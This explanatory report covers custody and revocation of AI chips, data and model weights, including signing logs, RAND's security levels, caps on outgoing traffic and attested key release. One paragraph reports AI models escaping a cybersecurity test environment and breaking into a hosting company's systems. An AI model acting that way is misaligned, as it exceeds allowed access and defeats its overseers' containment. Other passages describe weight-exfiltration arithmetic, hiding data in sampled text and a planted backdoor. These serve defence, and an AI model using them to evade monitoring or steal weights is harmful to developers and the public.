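# Verifiable custody and revocation of AI chips, training data and model weights

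## What custody and revocation mean for things that can be copied

An advanced AI system depends on specialised chips to do the computing, data to learn from, and model weights, which are the numbers it learns from that data. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies and governments often want to provide chips, data or weights on conditions (use only in one country, for one purpose or until a set date), check that the recipient meets them, and end the arrangement if it doesn't. Doing this for a chip is roughly like leasing out any expensive machine, but data and weights are files, which the recipient can copy.

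Custody means that a named party controls an artifact (a chip, a dataset or a weights file) and answers for where it is and how people use it. Custody is verifiable when someone who does not trust that party can check its claims. Revocation means withdrawing a permission, which is of little use if nobody can tell whether the other party has complied.

### Ownership, possession, access and custody

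A hospital group that buys 64 chips owns them. If a data-centre company keeps the chips in its racks, the company possesses them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that whoever possesses a chip configures its network connection and can disconnect everyone else. A doctor who types a question into a web page and gets an answer from a model has access to the model, though no part of the weights reaches her computer. A security team has custody of a weights file if it holds the only decryption key, logs every use of the key and has to explain the log to an outside auditor.

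These distinctions work well in law for physical things but badly for files. In England, a garage may keep a customer's car until he pays for the repair. Your Response, a database manager, tried to do the same with the subscriber database of Datateam, a magazine publisher, and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2014. According to the law firm CMS's *Tangible vs intangible*, the court held that control of a database is different from control of a physical object and does not amount to possession.

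Legal ownership of files is also unclear. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025), from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes that digital files as currently designed cannot be the subject of personal property rights. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), a digital thing may be property even if it is neither a "thing in possession" (a car) nor a "thing in action" (a debt), but the act does not declare any particular kind of file to be property. So a developer who finds its weights on a stranger's disk in England probably has to rely on contract, intellectual property or criminal law, all of which work imperfectly, especially across borders.

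The Law Commission uses "control" to mean a holder's practical ability to exclude others from a digital thing or give them access, and to use it. Custody also requires that the holder be named and have a duty to account for the thing.

### One chip, any number of files

The Law Commission defines a thing as rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily prejudices someone else's. A chip is rivalrous because it sits in one place and does a finite amount of work per second, and a stolen chip is missing from its rack. Weights and training data are not rivalrous, because they can be copied perfectly and the original holder loses only exclusivity. Copying a one-terabyte file over a network link of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes.

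*Computing Power* rates AI's ingredients, and the trained model that comes out of them, on how easily an outsider can detect them, how easily a holder can exclude others, and how easily anyone can measure them:

| | AI chips | Training data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be in two places at once? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does the holder lose to a thief? | The chip | Exclusivity | Exclusivity |
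| Detectability, per *Computing Power* | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability, per *Computing Power* | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability, per *Computing Power* | High | Medium | Low |

The "medium" rating for excluding others from data and models presumably reflects that a holder can keep a file private until it gets out. If a company notices an intruder running his own jobs on its chips, it can throw him out and the chips are as good as before, but if he has taken the weights, he still has his copy after he is thrown out. That copy is also hard to find later, because running a single copy takes comparatively little computing power.

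Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so there is little question of excluding anyone from them. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. The download also lacks the safeguards that a provider runs on its own servers.

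### What a custodian can prove

An auditor who wants to check that a custodian still holds a certain weights file usually uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing any part of the file changes the result, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The auditor, who has a reference copy, sends a fresh random number, and the custodian hashes the number together with the file and returns the result. Because the number is new, the custodian could not have computed the answer in advance. If the answer matches the auditor's own computation, the custodian either has the file or has a fast connection to someone who does.

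There is no test that shows a file has no other copies. A file does not record how often it has been copied, and a copy passes every test that the original passes. To prove that no other copy exists, the custodian would have to account for every disk in the world. This is easier for chips, because an inspector who finds a genuine chip with a given serial number in a rack in Oslo also learns that this chip is not in another country.

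Better logging can reveal some copies of model weights, but not all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a hash of whatever piece of the weights is in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. It rates the idea's feasibility as medium and puts it one to five years away. Such records could show in some detail what the logging chips held, but they would not reveal a copy stored on an unplugged drive.

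Cryptographers consider it impossible to prove that every copy of a digital file has been deleted. In *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019), Broadbent and Islam compare an encrypted message to a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe without ever having had the key, Alice knows that he cannot read what is inside, even if the key later becomes public. But Bob can return a digital file and keep a copy that is just as good. According to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020), a certificate of deletion from Bob can convince Alice only that he deleted one copy.

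There is an exception, and it comes from quantum physics, which rules out copying an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice encodes random bits into quantum particles in one of two ways, chosen at random for each particle, and masks her message with the bits that she encoded the first way. To delete the message, Bob measures every particle the second way. That gives him the right values for the second group, which Alice can check, and ruins the values that he would need to unmask the message. Leaving out a small error term, the proof rests on the relation

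$$H_{\min}(X \mid E) + H_{\max}(Z \mid Z') \ge n$$

for $n$ particles. The first term measures how hard the masking values $X$ are to guess from everything that Bob has kept ($E$). The second measures how far his certificate $Z'$ falls short of the correct values $Z$. A good certificate makes the second term small, so the first has to be large.

Certified deletion does little for a model that a customer runs. The guarantee holds only if the recipient produces the certificate before getting the key. Broadbent and Islam note that a recipient who has both the ciphertext and the key could read the message and still send a convincing proof of deletion. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes a dishonest receiver who does the same in a public-key version. When a model is in use, its key has already been released and its weights are in memory as ordinary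 bits.

### What revocation can undo

Ending someone's future access is the easiest kind of revocation. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can close the customer's account to block further requests. If the weights are on the customer's machines, the developer needs something else to withhold, such as the renewal of a lease (a permission that expires automatically) or the next release of a decryption key.

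Weights are harder to recover than chips. A leasing company can collect its 64 chips, check the serial numbers and know that the customer no longer has them. If a customer returns a drive with the weights on it, the developer knows that it has that drive but not whether the customer kept another copy.

Revoking an artifact does not by itself remove what people have already learned or made from it. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records (trains it further on them) and a patient later withdraws consent, deleting that patient's record from the database does not remove its influence on the model's weights. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. Developers face the same difficulty with derivatives, which are models made from another model by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or training on its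 outputs. Similarly, a government that seizes smuggled chips after a year does not get back the models that the smugglers' customers trained on them.

### An access policy for a hospital

An access policy is a written rule with six fields: who may use which artifact, where, for what purpose, until when, and on what evidence. Most of these fields have precedents. *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, from the web standards body W3C, builds permissions out of parties, assets, actions, constraints and duties. Its examples include a permission that applies only in Germany and another that starts on 1 January 2019. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined attribute-based access control for United States agencies, in which decisions depend on the attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. Evidence is a separate field here because the party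 granting the permission does not trust the party receiving it.

Take an invented case. A developer licenses a one-terabyte model (about 500 billion learned numbers, at two bytes each) to a hospital group for 90 days. The group runs the model on 64 chips in its own data centre and fine-tunes it on patient records. The developer's policy might read:

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who | The hospital group's clinical computing team; no subcontractors |
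| Which artifact | The one-terabyte weights file with a stated hash, and any fine-tuned version of it |
| Where | 64 chips, listed by serial number, in the group's own data centre |
| Purpose | Answering clinical staff's questions, and fine-tuning on the group's patient records; no training of other models on the outputs |
| End date | 31 March 2027, 90 days counting from 1 January |
| Required evidence | Before each release of the decryption key, fresh signed reports showing that the listed chips and the machines around them run the approved software |

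Some fields are much easier to check than others. A trustworthy clock is enough to check the end date. Purpose is much harder, because a report on which software is running does not show why a doctor asked a question or what a researcher later did with ten thousand saved answers.

The patient records need their own policy, under which the hospital group grants access and the developer is one of the parties to keep out. On 31 March there will also be a fine-tuned model that contains the developer's weights and traces of the group's patient records. Neither side can keep that model without taking something that belongs to the other, so the contract should specify in advance what happens to it.

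### Where the evidence comes from

Hashes identify files. The other evidence in the hospital policy needs signatures, encryption and attestation.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the key's holder vouched for exactly this file. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, has a format for signing AI models that lists the hash of every file in a model package and covers the whole list with one signature. A valid signature does not show whether the signing key was stolen, and it does not prevent copying.

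Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Copies of the scrambled file then matter little, so the custodian of a terabyte of data can focus on guarding a key that may be 32 bytes long. People can copy the key too, but it is easier to guard than the whole file.

Attestation is hardware-signed evidence about which software is running on a machine and in what state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that compares it with the evidence expected from a good machine, and a relying party that acts on the result. The evidence typically includes a hash of the software state, called a measurement, and often comes from a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the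 hardware isolates to hide its contents from the machine's own operator. In the hospital case, the hospital's machines are the attester, and the developer is the relying party that hands over the key or refuses.

### Who wants custody, and against whom

Developers want custody to guard against thieves, including outside hackers and their own staff, and against paying customers. Birkholz and colleagues list protection against customers among their standard uses, describing a manufacturer that ships a model inside its devices and wants to stop buyers from seeing how it works. OPAQUE, a company that sells isolated computing environments, released an open standard for encrypted weights in 2026. Its platform chief told Help Net Security, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

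Data owners also want protection. A hospital, for example, does not want the developer or whoever runs the servers to read its patient records. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that hardware operators cannot be sure a customer's encrypted workload is harmless. NVIDIA sells a product meant to address all of these concerns. In its reference architecture, the model arrives encrypted on the customer's machines, the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights, and the customer decides which inputs go in, where outputs go and which logs anyone may keep. According to NVIDIA's comparison, ordinary online services protect only the provider's model, open weights protect only the customer's data, and its own product protects both. This is a vendor's account, and the protection depends on the hardware resisting attacks by whoever has physical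 access to it.

States approach the problem through chips. A government that restricts chip exports wants to know whether smugglers have moved a chip it licensed for one country into another. Two governments that agree to limit AI development would also want to check each other's data centres, because neither would trust the other's records.

Finally, customers want protection from suppliers. *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model*, an article on buying AI by the consultancy Thoughtworks, tells firms to ask who runs the computation and who can see, stop or change it. It notes that one leading provider will shut down two model families in January 2027. The developer's power to revoke is a risk for the hospital group. If the developer refuses a key on day 40, the wards lose the model, whether because of a licence breach, a billing dispute or a mistake.

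## Accounting for every copy of a model inside the developer's systems

A developer has to know where all its own copies of a weights file are before it can promise a customer, such as a hospital or a government, control over that file. This is difficult because most steps in building and running a model produce another copy.

Suppose a developer is training the one-terabyte model from the hospital example. Every few hours the training program saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. The developer keeps 20 checkpoints and backs up each one in a second data centre, which makes 40 files. The last few checkpoints are probably good enough to be worth stealing. An evaluation team takes a copy of the finished model, and another team makes a compressed version that is cheaper to run. Once the model is in service, its weights have to be in the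 memory of the chips that run it. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, one copy needs at least 13 chips, and engineers would probably use 16. A service with 1,600 chips therefore holds 100 copies in memory, and another 100 on disk if each group of 16 chips loads the model from its own drive. That makes 242 copies in total, not counting any that researchers made for their own experiments.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including finding an additional, less secure copy. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server can take the weights however well the main copy is protected.

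### Writing the copies down

An inventory has to identify a file by its contents, since anyone can rename or move it. One hash of the whole file would do, but a tree of hashes is more practical at this size. The developer cuts the file into pieces called shards, say 1,000 of one gigabyte each, and computes the hash of each. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, joins the results in pairs again, and continues until one hash is left. Each step up the tree is

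$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that one value follows the other. Ten rounds are enough for up to 1,024 shards. The last hash, called the root, is 32 bytes long and depends on every bit of the terabyte. A server that holds only shard 417 can show that the shard belongs to the model by supplying it along with ten other hashes from the tree, 320 bytes in all. The auditor needs no other part of the file.

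The developer then signs the root together with a record of where the copy is, who is responsible for it, what it is for, which copy it came from and who approved it. The signed entry goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but exposes any change to old ones. The log usually has its own hash tree, and its operator periodically publishes that tree's root. An auditor who kept the log's root from last month can demand a short proof that this month's log still begins with the same entries. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, just under a kilobyte. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to the auditor and a regulator, so they should compare roots.

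OpenSSF's signing format covers part of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that sits beside the model, so a developer can sign even a terabyte-sized model without repackaging it. The format uses a flat list of hashes instead of a tree, and the list can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights. It also reserves a section for custom fields, where a developer could record a copy's location and custodian, although those fields were not yet supported in June 2025.

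The log comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training program proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate go into the log, and anyone can still check them after the certificate has expired. If a rogue insider signs a model under the company's name, the log makes that signature visible. Sigstore says this keeps the insider from releasing the model, but it helps only if someone checks the log, so the documentation for the signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

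These tools are meant mainly for models that a developer gives to other people. A company probably wouldn't want to list every internal checkpoint in a public log, but the tool also works with a private log, which an auditor would need permission to read. A more difficult problem is that the tool hashes files and file shards, and engineers preparing a model for serving often split it differently to suit their chips, which changes the hashes even though the weights stay the same. Compressing a model also changes its hashes. The inventory therefore needs a signed entry for each conversion, linking the new root hash to the old one. Ideally, the auditor can repeat the conversion and get the same result.

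### What the record proves

With a record like this, an auditor can take a file from any server, recompute its root, and find the entry it matches and who signed for it. The check catches changes that testing could easily miss. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by altering its built-in memory, and that the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's weights in a controlled experiment. Even a change that small gives the model a root that no longer matches the inventory. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a model's signature before they test its behaviour.

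A valid signature does not show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them, because an attacker could have altered the model beforehand. Google (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

The inventory also misses copies that nobody entered. If an engineer with permission to read the weights copies them to a private server, every existing entry is still correct and every proof still works. At its second security level, RAND recommends either blocking unapproved copies or regularly searching the company's network for them. Searching by hash finds only exact copies, so a thief can evade it by changing one bit or encrypting the file. Searching for any unexplained very large file is cruder but probably works better. A developer can also compare the inventory with the storage system's access log. If somebody read a terabyte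 and the inventory shows no new copy, that person should have to explain why. RAND also mentions decoys, such as a fake weights file that sets off an alarm when opened, but adds that many experts consider them ineffective.

TRACE is a format for recording what ran rather than which files exist. OPAQUE (2026), the company behind the encrypted-weights standard, introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped to develop the format. Each record is a signed file about the work of an AI agent, a model that acts by using other software. The sample record published with *TRACE v0.1* includes hashes of the weights, the policy in force and the agent's tool calls, along with a hardware measurement of the running software and the sensitivity of the data. Outsiders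 can use an append-only registry, built as a hash tree, to check that a record existed.

TRACE records are useful as a cross-check on the inventory of copies. If a record shows the model running on a machine that the inventory doesn't list, either the record or the inventory is wrong. How far to trust a record depends on the attestation behind it, and a thief who runs a stolen copy on his own machines won't file one. The format is still a developer preview, according to its documentation, and may change in incompatible ways. It had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many systems use it.

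### Fewer people and narrower access

The inventory misses any copy that people don't record, so a developer also has to make copying hard. RAND's third security level, meant to protect against criminal groups and insiders, allows 20 people to make copies of the weights. Up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them with a limit on output. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the authorised group shrinks to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

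Under RAND's scheme, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any copying of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, and the system records each one. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* includes two-person authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Requiring a second approver stops a lone employee or a hacker with one stolen login. Two colluding employees can get past this requirement, and so can an attacker who finds a flaw in the software that handles the approvals. RAND warns specifically about features that let a programmer force a change through without review.

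People who work with a model rarely need to read its weights, so the developer can give them narrower access. Customers send text and get text back. For researchers who adjust the model, RAND proposes two functions. One takes inputs and returns the model's final outputs. The other takes information about how those outputs should change and returns the corresponding changes for the inputs. The researchers never see the weights, but the functions need careful design. If a function returned one chosen weight per call, for example, an employee could extract the weights by calling it 500 billion times. RAND says that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work inside, fail its test because they give the user the full weights.

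For research that needs more freedom, RAND suggests letting people run any code they like on a protected server that returns only a little data. Its example limits conflict for a one-terabyte model. It suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes. But it also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a ceiling of, for example, 50 accounts, which would allow 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could collect a 250-gigabyte compressed version of the model in five months, so a developer that adopts personal quotas also needs a much lower limit on total output.

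### Capping outgoing traffic

The same idea works for a whole data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* puts the logic simply: if only 10 gigabytes leave the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however clever the attack. (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) is mainly about compressing the text that models write.) The time needed to remove a model over the network is

$$t = \frac{8S}{c\,r}$$

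where $S$ is the size in bytes, $r$ is the cap in bits per second and $c$ is the factor by which the thief compresses the file first. Without compression, a terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second it leaves in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, which could easily pass before anyone reacts to an alarm. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Compression considerably reduces the amount of data a thief must copy. The model in the example uses 16 bits per learned number, but RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits, so a thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size. Many large models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND thinks that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might already provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful size of their weights is at most a tenth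 of the actual size.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full model (1 TB) | 4-bit version (250 GB) | RAND's tenfold discount (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 5 percent of the full model per year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example for its fourth level, where hardware such as limited-bandwidth cables enforces the cap on all connections combined. The cap works out to about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem.

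A slow theft also gives the defenders more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models the thief's chance of success as $(1-p)^T$, where $p$ is the probability of detection on any one day and $T$ is the number of days. If $p$ is 1 percent, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second needs 93 days to copy the full model and has about a 39 percent chance of finishing undetected. That chance rises to about 79 percent with the 4-bit version and about 91 percent with a tenfold reduction in size. A cap on transfer speed therefore helps little without decent monitoring.

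Serving customers is the other difficulty, because a model that serves the public has to send answers out. If it sends 100 million answers a day of 2,000 bytes each, the total is 200 gigabytes a day, or about 18.5 megabits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second would block about 95 percent of the answers. If the cap were raised just enough to let them all through, an intruder who could fill the whole channel with weights could take the full terabyte in five days.

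Developers can narrow the gap in several ways. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so the developer can compress answers before they reach the cap and set the cap lower. If answers shrink to a tenth of their size, removing the uncompressed model takes 50 days instead of five. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable models send only a few bits at a time, in reply to questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, which prevents a compromised server from sending unrequested data.

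An intruder can still hide data inside genuine answers. A model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from several plausible ones, so someone who controls the picking can encode stolen data in text that reads normally. The developer can look for this by recomputing answers and checking whether the model would have produced them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Some attacks that carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token and 500 tokens per answer, even an intruder who controlled all 100 million daily answers would need more than three and a half years to send out the 4-bit version. But a 32-byte decryption key would fit into about 17 answers, so the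 cap would do little to stop a thief who already has an encrypted copy.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about network caps. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to those users. Judging by the arithmetic, much depends on the setting. A tight cap hardly disrupts a research cluster or a backup store, where little data needs to leave, but it would seriously constrain a popular public service. Network caps also can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so RAND calls for guards, locked doors and rooms without personal electronics as well.

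### Which security levels developers have reached

The numbered security levels for model weights come from the same RAND report, which draws on interviews with security specialists from government and industry and with staff of AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and assesses which of the 38 routes each class could use. The routes range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. Eight of them seem out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for leading states. Each security level is a set of measures meant to stop one class of attacker, and it includes all the measures from the levels below.

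| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption; a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only; control of stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; narrow interfaces; joint approval of full copies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware caps on output; protection of weights in use |
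| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, except for serving users |

RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some experts believed that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

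There is little evidence of what developers have done since then. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which a thief can sometimes learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It identifies 44 attack routes and defines five new levels. RAND writes that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most leading developers "might already be implementing" them. This cautious statement is not evidence that developers have reached SL4 or SL5.

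In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, whose security measures are meant to protect weights mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic conceded that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect. The attackers ASL-3 covers are similar to those in RAND's SL3 but not identical, because ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic called its caps on outgoing traffic preliminary, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites them as an example of strong guarantees against theft, which seems generous.

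At least one outsider doubts that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic Is Probably Not Meeting Its RSP Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules that promises a high degree of protection against most theft attempts by listed groups, including corporate espionage teams. Part of the dispute is whether potential spies include people at the partner companies that host Anthropic's models, who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to use the weights. If they do, the promise is much harder to keep. The critic is relying on published documents and has not inspected the systems, and Anthropic is assessing itself. An outside team would provide stronger evidence by trying to remove a decoy model and publishing the result.

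### Stolen weights and unauthorised use

Closing an account ends unauthorised access to a restricted model, for example by someone with an employee's stolen password, but does nothing about stolen weights. News reports can confuse unauthorised access with theft of weights, and a few attacks fall between the two because they start with access and end with something the attacker can keep. In model extraction, the attacker works out some of the weights from the model's answers to many carefully chosen questions. In distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate the answers.

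In the best-known intrusion of 2026 involving an AI developer, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in July, with some of their usual safeguards deliberately reduced, and found a way out of the test environment. The incident was neither a documented theft of weights nor a case of outsiders using a restricted model. OPAQUE cites it as a reason to adopt TRACE, arguing that a written policy does not prove which controls were working at the time. OPAQUE has a product to promote, but the point is fair. A trustworthy record would have helped investigators afterwards, although it would not by itself have kept the models inside the test environment.

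In 2024, RAND could point to one certain and one arguable case in which a leading model's weights had leaked permanently, both involving models the developer had already shared with others. This small number is not very reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network undetected for years, and many of its national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of the state attacks they know of.

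If a developer discovers an intruder, the copy inventory shows which versions of the model were on the machines he reached, and the cap limits how much he could have sent out over the network. In 30 days, a cap of 1 megabit per second would have let him send at most 324 gigabytes, which is about a third of the full model but more than the whole 4-bit version.

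## Running encrypted weights on a customer's hardware

Once the developer ships its model to the hospital group, it can no longer rely on its own approvals, inventories and network caps. The hospital's staff run the machines, and the administrator of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory. According to NVIDIA, the biggest risk for model providers is that the owner of the infrastructure will steal the weights.

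The usual remedy is to send the weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. A service called the key broker checks the proof and decides whether to release the key. NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture and OPAQUE's open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), both work this way. The WCM specifies the policy that goes with the weights and how a broker should apply it. As of September 2026, it had not reached version 1.0.

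Companies already sell products of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA chips to protect model weights on customers' premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix do the same for speech models.

### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the one-terabyte weights file. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the encrypted file to be included in the software package, kept on the customer's storage, or sent over the network after the machine starts.

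The developer also writes down the conditions for releasing the key. In WCM, these go into a manifest that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving software (the program that loads the model and answers requests) and states what hardware evidence the broker needs. The developer and the custodian, who runs the broker, both sign it. The broker then pins the manifest, which means that it stores the agreed manifest's identity in advance and rejects any other. If the broker checked only that the signatures were valid, the hospital could write its own manifest approving a modified program and sign it with its own keys.

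Next, the hospital's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer inside the trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the software as it loads. If an administrator has added code that writes the weights to a disk, the measurement changes and the broker will detect the change. NVIDIA also tells model providers to leave out unnecessary packages and switch off interactive administration.

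At this point, the server's operator also supplies a runtime policy that determines which programs may run inside the virtual machine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how Confidential Containers, the open-source software in NVIDIA's design, guards against a swapped policy. The operator must commit to the policy's hash at launch. A program inside the virtual machine checks the policy against that hash before it starts anything, and the hash appears in the evidence, where the broker can compare it with the approved hash.

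The software then requests the key from the broker, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The evidence has to include this number. Otherwise, the hospital could record valid evidence from an approved machine, alter the software and send the old evidence again.

The main processor now signs a report containing the measurement and the challenge, and the AI chip signs a report of its own. The broker needs both reports because, if only the processor were protected, approved software could load the weights into an AI chip whose memory the hospital can read. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the same exchange for a private chat service, where the server uses keys burnt in at manufacture to prove that its processor and AI chip are genuine and in confidential mode.

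The broker checks the signatures and compares the reports with the approved values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the broker rejects altered software, unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and AI chips in an unapproved state. The firmware check is needed because a genuine chip may run an old version with a known flaw. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must fail closed, releasing no key if there is any mismatch.

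A relay could still defeat all of these checks. Suppose the hospital has one approved machine and one with modified software. The modified machine asks for the key, passes the broker's challenge to the approved machine, and returns that machine's perfectly genuine answer as its own. To prevent this, the approved software creates a new pair of keys for each exchange, keeps the private one in protected memory, and has the hardware include the public one in the signed evidence. In simplified form, the evidence $E$ and the broker's reply $C$ are

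$$E = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\; H(n \,\|\, pk)\big), \qquad C = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(k)$$

where $m$ is the measurement, $n$ the challenge, $pk$ the new public key and $k$ the key to the weights. The modified machine can collect $C$ but cannot open it, because the private key is in the other machine. If it puts its own public key in place of $pk$, the signature no longer matches.

Finally, the software opens the reply and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The hospital's administrators can still restart or delete the virtual machine, but they cannot read it or attach the usual debugging tools. The broker logs each release without recording weights, keys or patients' data. If the hospital's 64 chips sit in eight servers, each server must complete the exchange separately. WCM also requires the software to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the software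 must stop serving and wipe the key.

### Tests of the Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE publishes a demonstration that anyone can run, and its platform chief, Imran Siddique, describes his own run in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The script creates a manifest, signs it with the developer's and the custodian's keys, pins it at the broker and requests the key twice. The broker released the key when the request carried the approved measurement, but refused when the script changed the measurement, because the new value was not on the manifest's list.

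The standard also includes 91 test cases, covering signatures on manifests, decisions to release keys, custody while the model runs, and records of derivatives. The reference software passed all 91, but Siddique acknowledges that this is a self-test. It uses synthetic evidence, and no case checks the cryptographic signatures of AI chips. Help Net Security reports that in the demonstration, the broker and the software requesting the key run in a single ordinary Python process, with a placeholder for the key. A programmer can use the tests to check whether the release rules work as written, but they do not show that any machine can keep weights secret.

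OPAQUE separately claims to have run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 (a widely used AI chip) and AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. That would be stronger evidence, but it is the company's account of its own test. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This should help a customer confirm that it has the published code, but it doesn't test the hardware. The hospital and the developer would have to repeat the exchange on the machines they intend to use.

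### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside an AI chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that large matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed. The delay comes from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip, because the machine has to encrypt it. On the B300, sustained transfers to the chip slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

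Confidential mode also slows short commands. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that sending one command to a B200 chip took about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 normally. Its small test program imitates a language model producing text and needs about 181 commands per step. When the program sent the commands one at a time, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When it bundled them into a single submission, the ratio fell to 1.04.

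Much of the cost therefore depends on the serving software, and published figures differ widely:

| Measured by | Hardware and work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, long answers | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | Steps take about 10–13% longer |
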